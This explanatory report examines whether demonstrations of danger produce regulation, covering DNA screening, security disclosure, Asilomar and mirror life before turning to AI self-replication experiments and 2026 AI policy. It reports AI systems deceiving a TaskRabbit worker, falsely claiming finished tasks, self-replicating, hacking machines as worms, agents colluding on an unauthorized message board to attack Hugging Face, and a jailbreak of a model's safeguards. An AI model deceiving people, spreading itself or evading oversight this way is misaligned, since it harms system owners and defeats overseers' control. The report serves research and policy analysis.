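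This test can't have caused the first American screening requirement. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had already required people who receive federal research money to buy DNA only from companies that screen. His administration published the details in April 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace these rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the future of screening after Trump's order as uncertain.

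The new rules came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will test suppliers and their software with realistic orders. If the agency gets the money to do this, demonstrations like Esvelt's would become routine evaluations.

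Screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders is now mandatory in the United States for some buyers, and the full rules are due to apply from October 2027. They will not cover private laboratories and individuals unless Congress passes one of two pending bills. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

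Factors other than the tests also favored screening rules. Hopkins attributes the political support for screening to bipartisan concern about national security and industry's own wish for legal requirements, as well as to biosecurity incidents. Companies that pay for screening lose business to rivals that don't, so a rule that binds everyone protects them, whereas gain-of-function researchers had no such reason to want a ban.

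Screening helps less if a rejected buyer can try another supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. Even then, a buyer who approached ten suppliers at random would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one that missed a dangerous sequence. But the first supplier would have a 90 percent chance of refusing him, and if it also told the authorities, they might stop him before he tried the rest. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and publications to avoid revealing which suppliers are weak. This is a good reason to publish overall results, as was done with the 1918 test, but name the weak suppliers only to regulators.

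Microsoft researchers went further in controlling what they published. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. The variants had altered genetic sequences but might have kept the proteins' function, and screening software missed many of them. The team never made the proteins, so it could not say how many would have worked.

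The Microsoft researchers told software makers and government officials in confidence before publishing, and worked with the makers on a repair. The updated software caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to be dangerous. An independent organisation now decides who can see the study's data, with stricter checks for the more sensitive parts. The NSABB had wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2011, but nobody had built one. The Microsoft study led to a repair within months without a new law, but the repair depended on suppliers choosing to install the update.

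### Repairs, recalls and laws in computer security

In March 2007 researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by sending it commands over a computer network. The US Department of Homeland Security had paid for this demonstration, the Aurora test, to find out whether hackers could physically damage the electricity grid. Officials warned power companies privately, and CNN broadcast a video of the smoking generator that September.

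Power companies could have protected their generators by installing better equipment, but the warning was only a recommendation. At a hearing in 2008, members of Congress accused the industry's standards body of overstating how many companies had acted. The first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid took effect that year, but Congress had authorised them in 2005, after a huge blackout, and the standards body had submitted them before the test. In 2010 the House passed a bill that would have let the federal energy regulator order emergency protections, but the Senate didn't pass it.

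Details of the Aurora test didn't stay secret either. In 2014 the department accidentally released more than 800 pages on it to someone who had asked about an unrelated cyberattack also called Aurora.

The hackers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek got a much faster response. In July 2015 they took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet and cut its power while a journalist from *Wired* was driving it on a motorway. Three days after the journalist's article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. Many people criticised the hackers for doing this in traffic, which was unnecessarily dangerous.

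The researchers had been telling Fiat Chrysler about their work for almost nine months, and the company had quietly released an update a few days before the article. But owners had to install it themselves or take the car to a dealer. The article seems to have prompted a recall, which reached far more people.

It also helped that Fiat Chrysler had made all the vehicles and could repair them fairly cheaply. US law had allowed the government to order recalls of unsafe cars since 1966, so the company knew what might happen if it refused. The danger to the grid involved many companies and expensive equipment, and no authority could quickly order those companies to fix it. A dramatic demonstration therefore led to quicker repairs where a rule already existed.

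Neither demonstration quickly produced a new law. Two US senators introduced a car cybersecurity bill on the day the Jeep article appeared, but Congress never passed it. In 2020 a United Nations forum adopted rules on vehicle cybersecurity, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024. The Jeep hack probably helped draw regulators' attention to the subject, but internet-connected cars were spreading so quickly that regulators would have had to deal with it anyway.

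Software flaws are numerous enough for researchers to measure the effect of disclosing them publicly. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared how quickly companies fixed flaws before and after disclosure. Disclosure raised the chance of a fix at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Companies also fixed more serious flaws faster.

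If a company has a 1 percent chance each day of fixing a secret flaw, users will wait 100 days on average. If disclosure raises the chance to 2.5 percent, the average wait falls to 40 days. Attackers also learn about the flaw, so disclosure reduces the total damage before the fix only if it multiplies the daily damage by less than 2.5. Many users are then slow to install the fix.

Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately and set a date for publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline works like a private trigger rule, since the company knows that a public demonstration will follow if it does nothing. This method suits flaws that can be repaired in that time, but it would not have worked for Fouchier's bird flu research, because no one could have made people immune to the virus in 90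 days.

### Restraint before anyone showed harm

Biologists have twice agreed to limit their research before anyone had demonstrated the harm they feared. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that they could combine DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Their bacteria hurt nobody, but other biologists worried that someone might put genes from a cancer virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

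Paul Berg had postponed an experiment of this kind, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and not to do a few experiments.

NIH turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. Institutions must follow them to receive NIH funding, according to NIH (2026), and in August 2026 the agency proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all hazardous biological research. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on private laboratories in 1977. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to do the same nationally, but passed none after scientists lobbied against new laws.

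Researchers at NIH then tested the danger under strict containment. They put the genes of a virus that infects mice into bacteria and found that the bacteria rarely, if ever, infected mice with it. NIH had begun to relax its guidelines by the time the researchers published in 1979. Demonstrations can therefore help loosen precautionary rules, which makes such rules less burdensome to adopt.

At Asilomar, the scientists' authority largely served in place of a demonstration. The people asking for restraint understood the experiments and wanted to do them, so others had reason to take their worries seriously. Their interests also limited what they proposed. They left biological weapons off the agenda, and many hoped that regulating themselves would keep Congress from regulating them.

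The campaign against mirror life began with a similar act of restraint. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells or had hoped to. They asked researchers not to create mirror organisms and funders not to pay for the work.

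Nobody can safely demonstrate this danger, because a convincing demonstration would require making the bacterium. The scientists instead published a technical report of about 300 pages. They drew on experiments with mirror molecules, which the body's enzymes often fail to break down, and on what biologists know about immunity and ecology. They estimated that making a mirror bacterium would take at least ten years.

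The researchers who gave up their own plans provided evidence of danger that a report alone could not. Suppose a scientist would abandon her project 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 5 percent of the time if it weren't. She would be 12 times as likely to abandon it if the danger were real, so a lawmaker who had put the chance of real danger at 10 percent should raise it to 57 percent after learning that she did. A second scientist's decision would add less if both had relied on the same report, because they could be making the same mistake.

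In July 2026, 19 months after the *Science* article, the U.S. Government included mirror organisms in its ban on funding dangerous research. It did so in a footnote to a policy that officials were already writing for other reasons. The ban on funding work like Fouchier's took almost 15 years. But no company sold mirror bacteria, and hardly anyone's career yet depended on making them, whereas many virologists considered gain-of-function work essential to preparing for a pandemic. The difference in speed therefore doesn't show that arguments work better than demonstrations.

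The restraint is also untested. 虎嗅网 reported in September 2026 that no government had passed a law against mirror-life research and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it. The American policy doesn't cover privately funded research or laboratories in other countries. The work will be harder to give up if somebody gets close to making a mirror cell and finds a profitable use for one.

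## What has followed demonstrations of self-replication?

People worried about machines that could copy themselves long before anyone knew how to build them. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things atom by atom, including more assemblers. If each assembler copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that assemblers able to feed on natural materials could outcompete bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

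### A danger nobody demonstrated

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published voluntary guidelines for the field in 2000. The main rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could follow this rule by making the replicators depend on an ingredient that doesn't exist in nature.

The same year, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that researchers should give up such work. Congress instead decided to fund more nanotechnology, and in December 2003 the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The Act's only response to Drexler's warning was to require a study of whether self-replicating machines, among other things, needed standards or guidelines.

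In a 2006 report, a National Research Council committee said nobody could reliably predict from theory what molecular manufacturing would achieve, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. By then Drexler had changed his emphasis. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators, because the machinery could stay fixed in place and run on chemicals that people supplied. They thought somebody could still build a runaway replicator, but only through deliberate and difficult work, and they were more worried about weapons and other misuse.

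Regulators meanwhile concentrated on the tiny particles that companies were already putting into products. Since 2013, for example, the EU has required cosmetics makers to disclose them on the label. Fear of replicators led to guidelines and a study but no restrictions. Nobody has built a replicator, so the lack of a law has done no visible harm, and we can't tell whether a working one would have changed lawmakers' minds.

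### Can a language model copy itself?

An AI system is much easier to copy than a molecular machine, because it consists of files. The largest file holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A working copy also needs software to run the model and a "harness", the program that lets the model use tools and act on a computer. Researchers test whether a system can install and start all of this by itself.

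Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI invited outsiders to test whether the model could replicate itself. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, gave it tasks such as setting up another language model on a new server. The center found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, though the versions it tested were earlier than the one OpenAI released. The press paid more attention to an exchange during the tests with a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether the client was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

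In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two weaker models could already copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They gave freely downloadable models from Meta and Alibaba a harness and told each to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Neither model refused in any of its ten attempts. Alibaba's produced a separate, working copy nine times and Meta's five times.

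The task was easier than the title of the paper suggests. In these trials the copy appeared on the same computer as the original, where the system already had access to its own files, so it didn't have to break into anything, pay for anything or hide. The researchers had earlier got a system to copy itself to a second machine, but only on their own local network. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critical review, describes the process as little more than copying and running files, checking port numbers and writing simple scripts. It also criticizes gaps in the statistics. With only ten attempts, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 60 to 98 percent, and five successes with a rate from about 24 to 76 percent.

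Pan and colleagues also reported that a system had copied itself to avoid shutdown. But they had added code that detected the shutdown and instructed the system to copy itself first. This showed what a malicious user could do with such a system, but not whether it would try to avoid shutdown unprompted. In one failed attempt, a system stopped the program running its own model because it had identified a possible technical conflict.

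Later evidence has supported the paper's basic result more than the claim in its title. The same group tested models from eight families in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). According to Air and colleagues, a model less than half the size of the earlier two succeeded 70 percent of the time.

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a much broader set of tests that divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping the copies running while avoiding human control. The best of seven models scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but it had ten tries at each task and needed only one success. A model that succeeds in 7 percent of single attempts will succeed at least once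 in ten about half the time, so these scores don't show that the model can do the tasks reliably.

The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. None faked an identity document well enough to pass a simple check, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

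AISI argued that a model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate in the wild, but did not claim that a model that passes them all can. The argument depends on having listed the right tasks. For example, a model that steals computing power doesn't need to pass an identity check.

### Breaking into other machines

Palisade's experiment of May 2026 took that approach. Air and colleagues tested freely downloadable models, which copied themselves, and three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Claude has no access to its own weights, so it installed a copy of Alibaba's Qwen model. The widely reported success rate of 81 percent therefore measures how often Claude Opus 4.6 installed another company's model on a computer it had hacked.

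The percentages below leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade's researchers linked the improvement to better hacking and coding. But even the oldest model broke into its target every time, so nearly all the improvement in this experiment came from moving the files and getting the copy to run. The targets were too easy to show whether the models had become better at hacking.

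In one trial, a Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. The model had succeeded in 33 percent of single-step attempts. At that rate, three steps in a row would succeed about once in 28 tries. The trial shows that such a chain is possible, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would happen.

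Palisade also built a public simulator in which Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers call the result an upper limit. A simple formula shows how much depends on this assumption. Let n be the number of suitable machines that a copy attacks before somebody removes it, and s the chance that each attack produces a working copy. The number of copies grows only if

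n × s > 1

If s is 0.81, two suitable machines per copy are enough. If better defences reduce s to 0.01, each copy has to attack more than 100 machines before someone notices it, and each machine needs a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model. Palisade measured s on machines it had built to be vulnerable, and didn't measure n. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle.

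Outside experts made similar points. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer of a consultancy, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the system had carried out a series of fairly standard break-in tasks. He was more worried about criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks than about a model roaming the internet. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who builds AI systems, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a malicious program that spreads by copying itself between computers.

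The experts also expected a monitored company to notice somebody moving files as large as the bigger Qwen model, which took up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that big transfers are routine in companies that run AI systems, and that a typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, while each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Both sides could be right about different networks, so it is hard to generalise from an experiment without any defences.

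Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves unprompted when they were under operational pressure and controlled a group of computers. AISI reported seeing no spontaneous attempts, but the two teams put their models in different situations, which may explain the apparent conflict. A tendency that appears only under particular pressure still matters, because companies may create the same pressure by accident.

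In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto described a more capable system in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). Their worm uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine, whereas the WannaCry worm of 2017 exploited a fixed flaw that computer owners could repair to stop it. The new worm ran its model on processors in the machines it had captured, so spreading further cost an attacker nothing.

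The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 machines 15 times, for seven days each. On average, it found the weakness in about 31 machines, took control of 23 and installed itself on 20. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. A company that takes months to install security patches would be badly exposed to such a worm.

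The Toronto network was also easy to attack. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers had written tools that handled most of the steps in installing copies. Small devices couldn't run the model, so the copies on them relied on captured machines that could. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which would give an attentive company time to react.

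In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, multiplied the worm's success rates for finding weaknesses, exploiting them and installing a copy, and got about 37 percent for a complete attack. He expects people to need defensive AI systems that hunt such worms across the internet. That would mean releasing more software that acts without supervision, which could create new problems.

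Palisade put its code, instructions and records of its runs online, whereas Guan and colleagues withheld their code and parts of their method. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before publishing. They plan to give the code only to researchers their university has vetted. In Bostrom's terms, both teams spread the idea, but Palisade also spread the data. However, Palisade used general-purpose harnesses and easy targets, so an experienced criminal would learn little from its code.

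### Television boxes and ovens

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic moved the discussion from data centres to household devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company split one of Google's small models across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly.

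In a separate experiment, Anthropic set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and get an AI model running on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only freely downloadable model to finish the test, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence.

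Anthropic also let copies of a small model leave notes for their successors. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that success at the set-up task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to 84 percent by the fifth. A worm that improved this way could become harder to stop as it spread, but the models improved on only a single task and were not spreading through a network.

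None of these experiments combined a small model, real household devices and unassisted spread. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had not shown a rogue AI system spreading across real household devices. Gregory Kurtzer, who heads the software company CIQ, pointed out that Anthropic's testing software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines didn't require a password. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate the headline's claim.

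Kurtzer is right about the headline. His point about passwords is weaker here than it would be for a company network, because many household devices are this insecure. Cybernews mentions Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. Ordinary malware had captured them, so small models may have less trouble finding targets than Palisade's large ones did. It is harder to say what a slow AI model would add to malware that already spreads so well. Anthropic says it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, and in its tests a small model got an AI system running on eight of nine types of hardware.

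Anthropic measured how quickly small models had improved and projected that one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. It thought small models that copy their own weights from device to device might follow soon afterwards. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps from the tests that GLM-5.2 passed. A small model could therefore fulfil the projection by passing a simplified test, without infecting any household device.

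As far as is publicly known, nobody outside Anthropic has tested this projection. A fair test would run the best models with fewer than 30 billion parameters on the same eight-machine task at the end of the year. It would need many more than five trials, because four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 38 to 96 percent. If every small model failed, Anthropic would have been wrong about the date, but small models might still succeed a few months later.

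### Red lines that came before the evidence

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, met in Beijing and signed a statement on "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The statement was not binding, but Pan and colleagues used its language nine months later when they announced that AI had crossed this red line.

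Whether these systems broke the rule depends on how one reads it. The Fudan researchers approved the copying by asking for it, but they gave no assistance while it happened. Their systems and Palisade's broke the rule if it forbids the ability to replicate without help, but none of these experiments broke it if it forbids only replication that nobody has authorised.

Lawmakers would have to choose between banning the ability to self-replicate and banning unauthorised replication, and both options have problems. A ban on the ability would apply to models that people have already downloaded, which no company can recall as Fiat Chrysler recalled its Jeeps. A ban on unauthorised replication would be easier to justify, but much of what it would cover is already a crime in the many countries that prohibit breaking into computers, with or without AI. It would add most when a system spreads without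 anyone intending it to, and lawmakers would then have to decide who is responsible.

The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in the same month as the Beijing meeting. The Act's preamble includes models that copy themselves among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should consider. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which explains how those developers can meet their duties under the Act, lists the ability to self-replicate as a possible source of large-scale risk. Developers who sign the code also commit to reporting serious security breaches within five days, including any in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control. Signing is voluntary, but developers must meet their duties under the Act either way.

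These European rules are the closest thing to binding regulation of self-replication. They require companies to assess and reduce the risk but don't prohibit the ability. The demonstrations can't be why the Act mentions self-replication, because Parliament had approved the text nine months before the Fudan paper. The code came out after both that paper and RepliBench, so they may have influenced its details, though its drafters already had the Act's preamble to work from.

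In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. The call's supporting material suggests a ban on systems that can replicate or greatly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and credits the idea to the Beijing meeting. Campaigners had gained better evidence since that meeting, from the Fudan experiment and RepliBench, but were still asking for much the same rule. By October 2026, governments had announced no such agreement.

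### Why did companies relax their own limits?

AI companies had promised to treat self-replication as a danger before anyone claimed to have demonstrated it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, if a model showed early signs of autonomous replication. It defined these signs as a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks. This made the promise easy to check, but it also meant that a capable model could fall below the threshold if it was tested badly.

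The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy has two main thresholds, one for help with dangerous weapons and one for autonomous AI research. It turned replication into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not automatically have to apply them. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the new version, explains the changes in general terms, as better methods of assessing capabilities and safeguards in proportion to the risk. Those are reasons to revise a policy, but they don't explain why replication in particular deserved a weaker response.

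Critics argued over whether Anthropic had followed its old policy before changing it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion, examines a warning line the company had used in its tests. A model reached the line if it passed at least half of five tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. One contributor concluded that it was not clear that Anthropic had changed its policy without saying so, but that it might have chosen a poor test.

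Anthropic dropped replication from the relevant thresholds in the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which also presents its capability thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry. Palisade published its results three months later, and they would have given critics a strong argument that Claude Opus 4.6 had triggered the original rule if it had still applied. But the change made little practical difference to that model. Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, starting with Claude Opus 4, because of the danger of biological weapons.

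OpenAI started with a stricter rule in its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023). Pan and colleagues note that the framework treated self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. If a model's risk remained critical even with safeguards, OpenAI would stop developing it.

In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication out of the group of capabilities that can hold up a release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places it in the new "research categories", which are for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for closer tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, those criteria require a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it was still working out how replication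 would lead to harm and how to test for it.

There is a reasonable case for this change. A copy of a model on a stolen computer does little damage unless it does something harmful, such as attack other systems, and OpenAI already tracked that ability. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary by thezvi, objects that a company must also defend itself against threats it can't describe in detail, especially from systems that act on their own.

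The demonstrations have weakened part of OpenAI's case. Researchers can now measure replication fairly well, at least under easy conditions, and a worm that runs on thousands of other people's computers would be hard to reverse. Severity remains an open question because nobody has shown that a replicating model would do more damage than the same hacking skills without replication.

Both companies may have relaxed their limits because their models were about to exceed them. The dates are consistent with this but don't prove it. Anthropic first changed its limits two months before the Fudan paper, and OpenAI changed its limits in the same month that AISI reported a clear upward trend. The companies may also have learned that copying was a poor measure of danger, much as Drexler and Phoenix decided that runaway replicators were not the main risk of nanotechnology. But unlike Drexler and Phoenix,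 the companies were revising rules that could have delayed their own products.

Restoring the old thresholds would not have stopped any of the freely downloadable models from copying themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises do not bind Alibaba or Z.ai, and Guan and colleagues warn that no single company controls all of the model, hardware and harness that such a worm would use.

### Could a law have come from somewhere else?

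No binding rule appears to have resulted from any of these demonstrations. The GPT-4 test found little to regulate, and the rules that mention self-replication were already being developed before the Fudan paper. The three demonstrations of 2026 drew international press coverage, which puts them on the first step of the outcome scale. It is too early to call them failures, since even the policy that followed the bird flu experiments took several months, although it was based on a proposal that was already years old.

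Some binding rules that were not written for AI would still make an AI worm less dangerous. In 2016 a worm called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, mostly by trying default passwords that owners had never changed. Since April 2024, UK law has prohibited manufacturers from selling connected consumer devices with a shared default password. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to apply from December 2027, will require manufacturers to fix security flaws in most connected products. Such laws lower the chance that an attack succeeds (s in the formula for a worm's growth), whether or not the worm uses AI. They followed years of attacks with ordinary malware, and they apply to manufacturers, which regulators can identify and fine.

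## Did the AI capabilities and incidents of 2026 lead to regulation?

By 1 December 2026, Congress had passed no law to control the dangers of the most powerful AI models, although several events that year had given it reason to consider one. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving the AI industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly.

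The announcement of Mythos Preview was a demonstration, the break-ins were incidents, and Coxon gave a verbal warning. In the same months, the White House, members of Congress and several states produced many measures. Some clearly responded to the events, but others had started earlier.

### From Mythos Preview to a voluntary order

Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, partly so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) singles out the announcement of Mythos Preview as a reason the White House, which had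 resisted regulation, decided to back some safety measures.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the order's binding instructions are for federal agencies, which must better defend government computers. Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that its section on testing doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of new models. The order is therefore on the third step of the outcome scale, voluntary commitment.

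Mythos Preview probably had a large influence on the order. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, which the model had demonstrated, rather than the ability to help with biological weapons. The administration had also taken a very different position two months before the announcement. In February the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Republican wrote the bill, which passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

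OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to government testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to it before Trump signed the order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

The order could have been much stricter. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made testing mandatory. A later draft gave the government up to 90 days for its tests, and Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* recounts that the White House postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness. Trump said he was concerned about America's lead over China. Officials seem to have wanted tests because of what Mythos Preview could do, and Trump seems to have accepted only a weak version because he feared slowing American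 companies down.

On the day he signed, OpenAI published a paper asking for compulsory testing before release. The Decoder points out that such a rule would favour large companies that can afford to comply. Still, a leading developer had asked for more regulation than the government was offering.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took much stronger action when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, with safeguards against its use for hacking. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the company disabled both models for all customers.

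Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the company as saying it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic considered the government's action disproportionate. The government published no details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had overreacted to a minor weakness or had better evidence than it shared with the company.

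The order was binding and Anthropic obeyed it, which makes it the firmest American response of the year to a dangerous AI capability. The government could act within days because it used export controls, a power it already had, much as Fiat Chrysler's quick recall depended on an existing law. But the order applied to one company and gave other developers no standard to meet. It also kept Anthropic's best models off the market only briefly, since the company released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

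It is also hard to know how much the jailbreak mattered. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Relations with parts of the government had begun to improve by June, which makes it less likely that the government was simply retaliating. Still, public standards and an independent tester would have made it easier for the government to show that it was acting because of the model and not the company.

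Anthropic's proposed law would make such shutdowns harder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that the company shared privately with members of Congress. It would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The expected disaster would have to cost over $1 billion, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge.

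A judge would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the thresholds might be hard to apply before a disaster. According to Baker Botts, none of the incidents the laboratories had recently disclosed caused enough damage to meet them. The department would have to argue from near misses, and a company could answer that nothing terrible had happened. The draft draws on a framework that Anthropic published in June, so the July break-ins can't have inspired its main ideas. In November it was only a private draft, and it would not reach even the second step of the scale until a member of Congress introduced it.

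### What did the Hugging Face attack change?

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. METR later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board during the evaluation, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A company that defied such an order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

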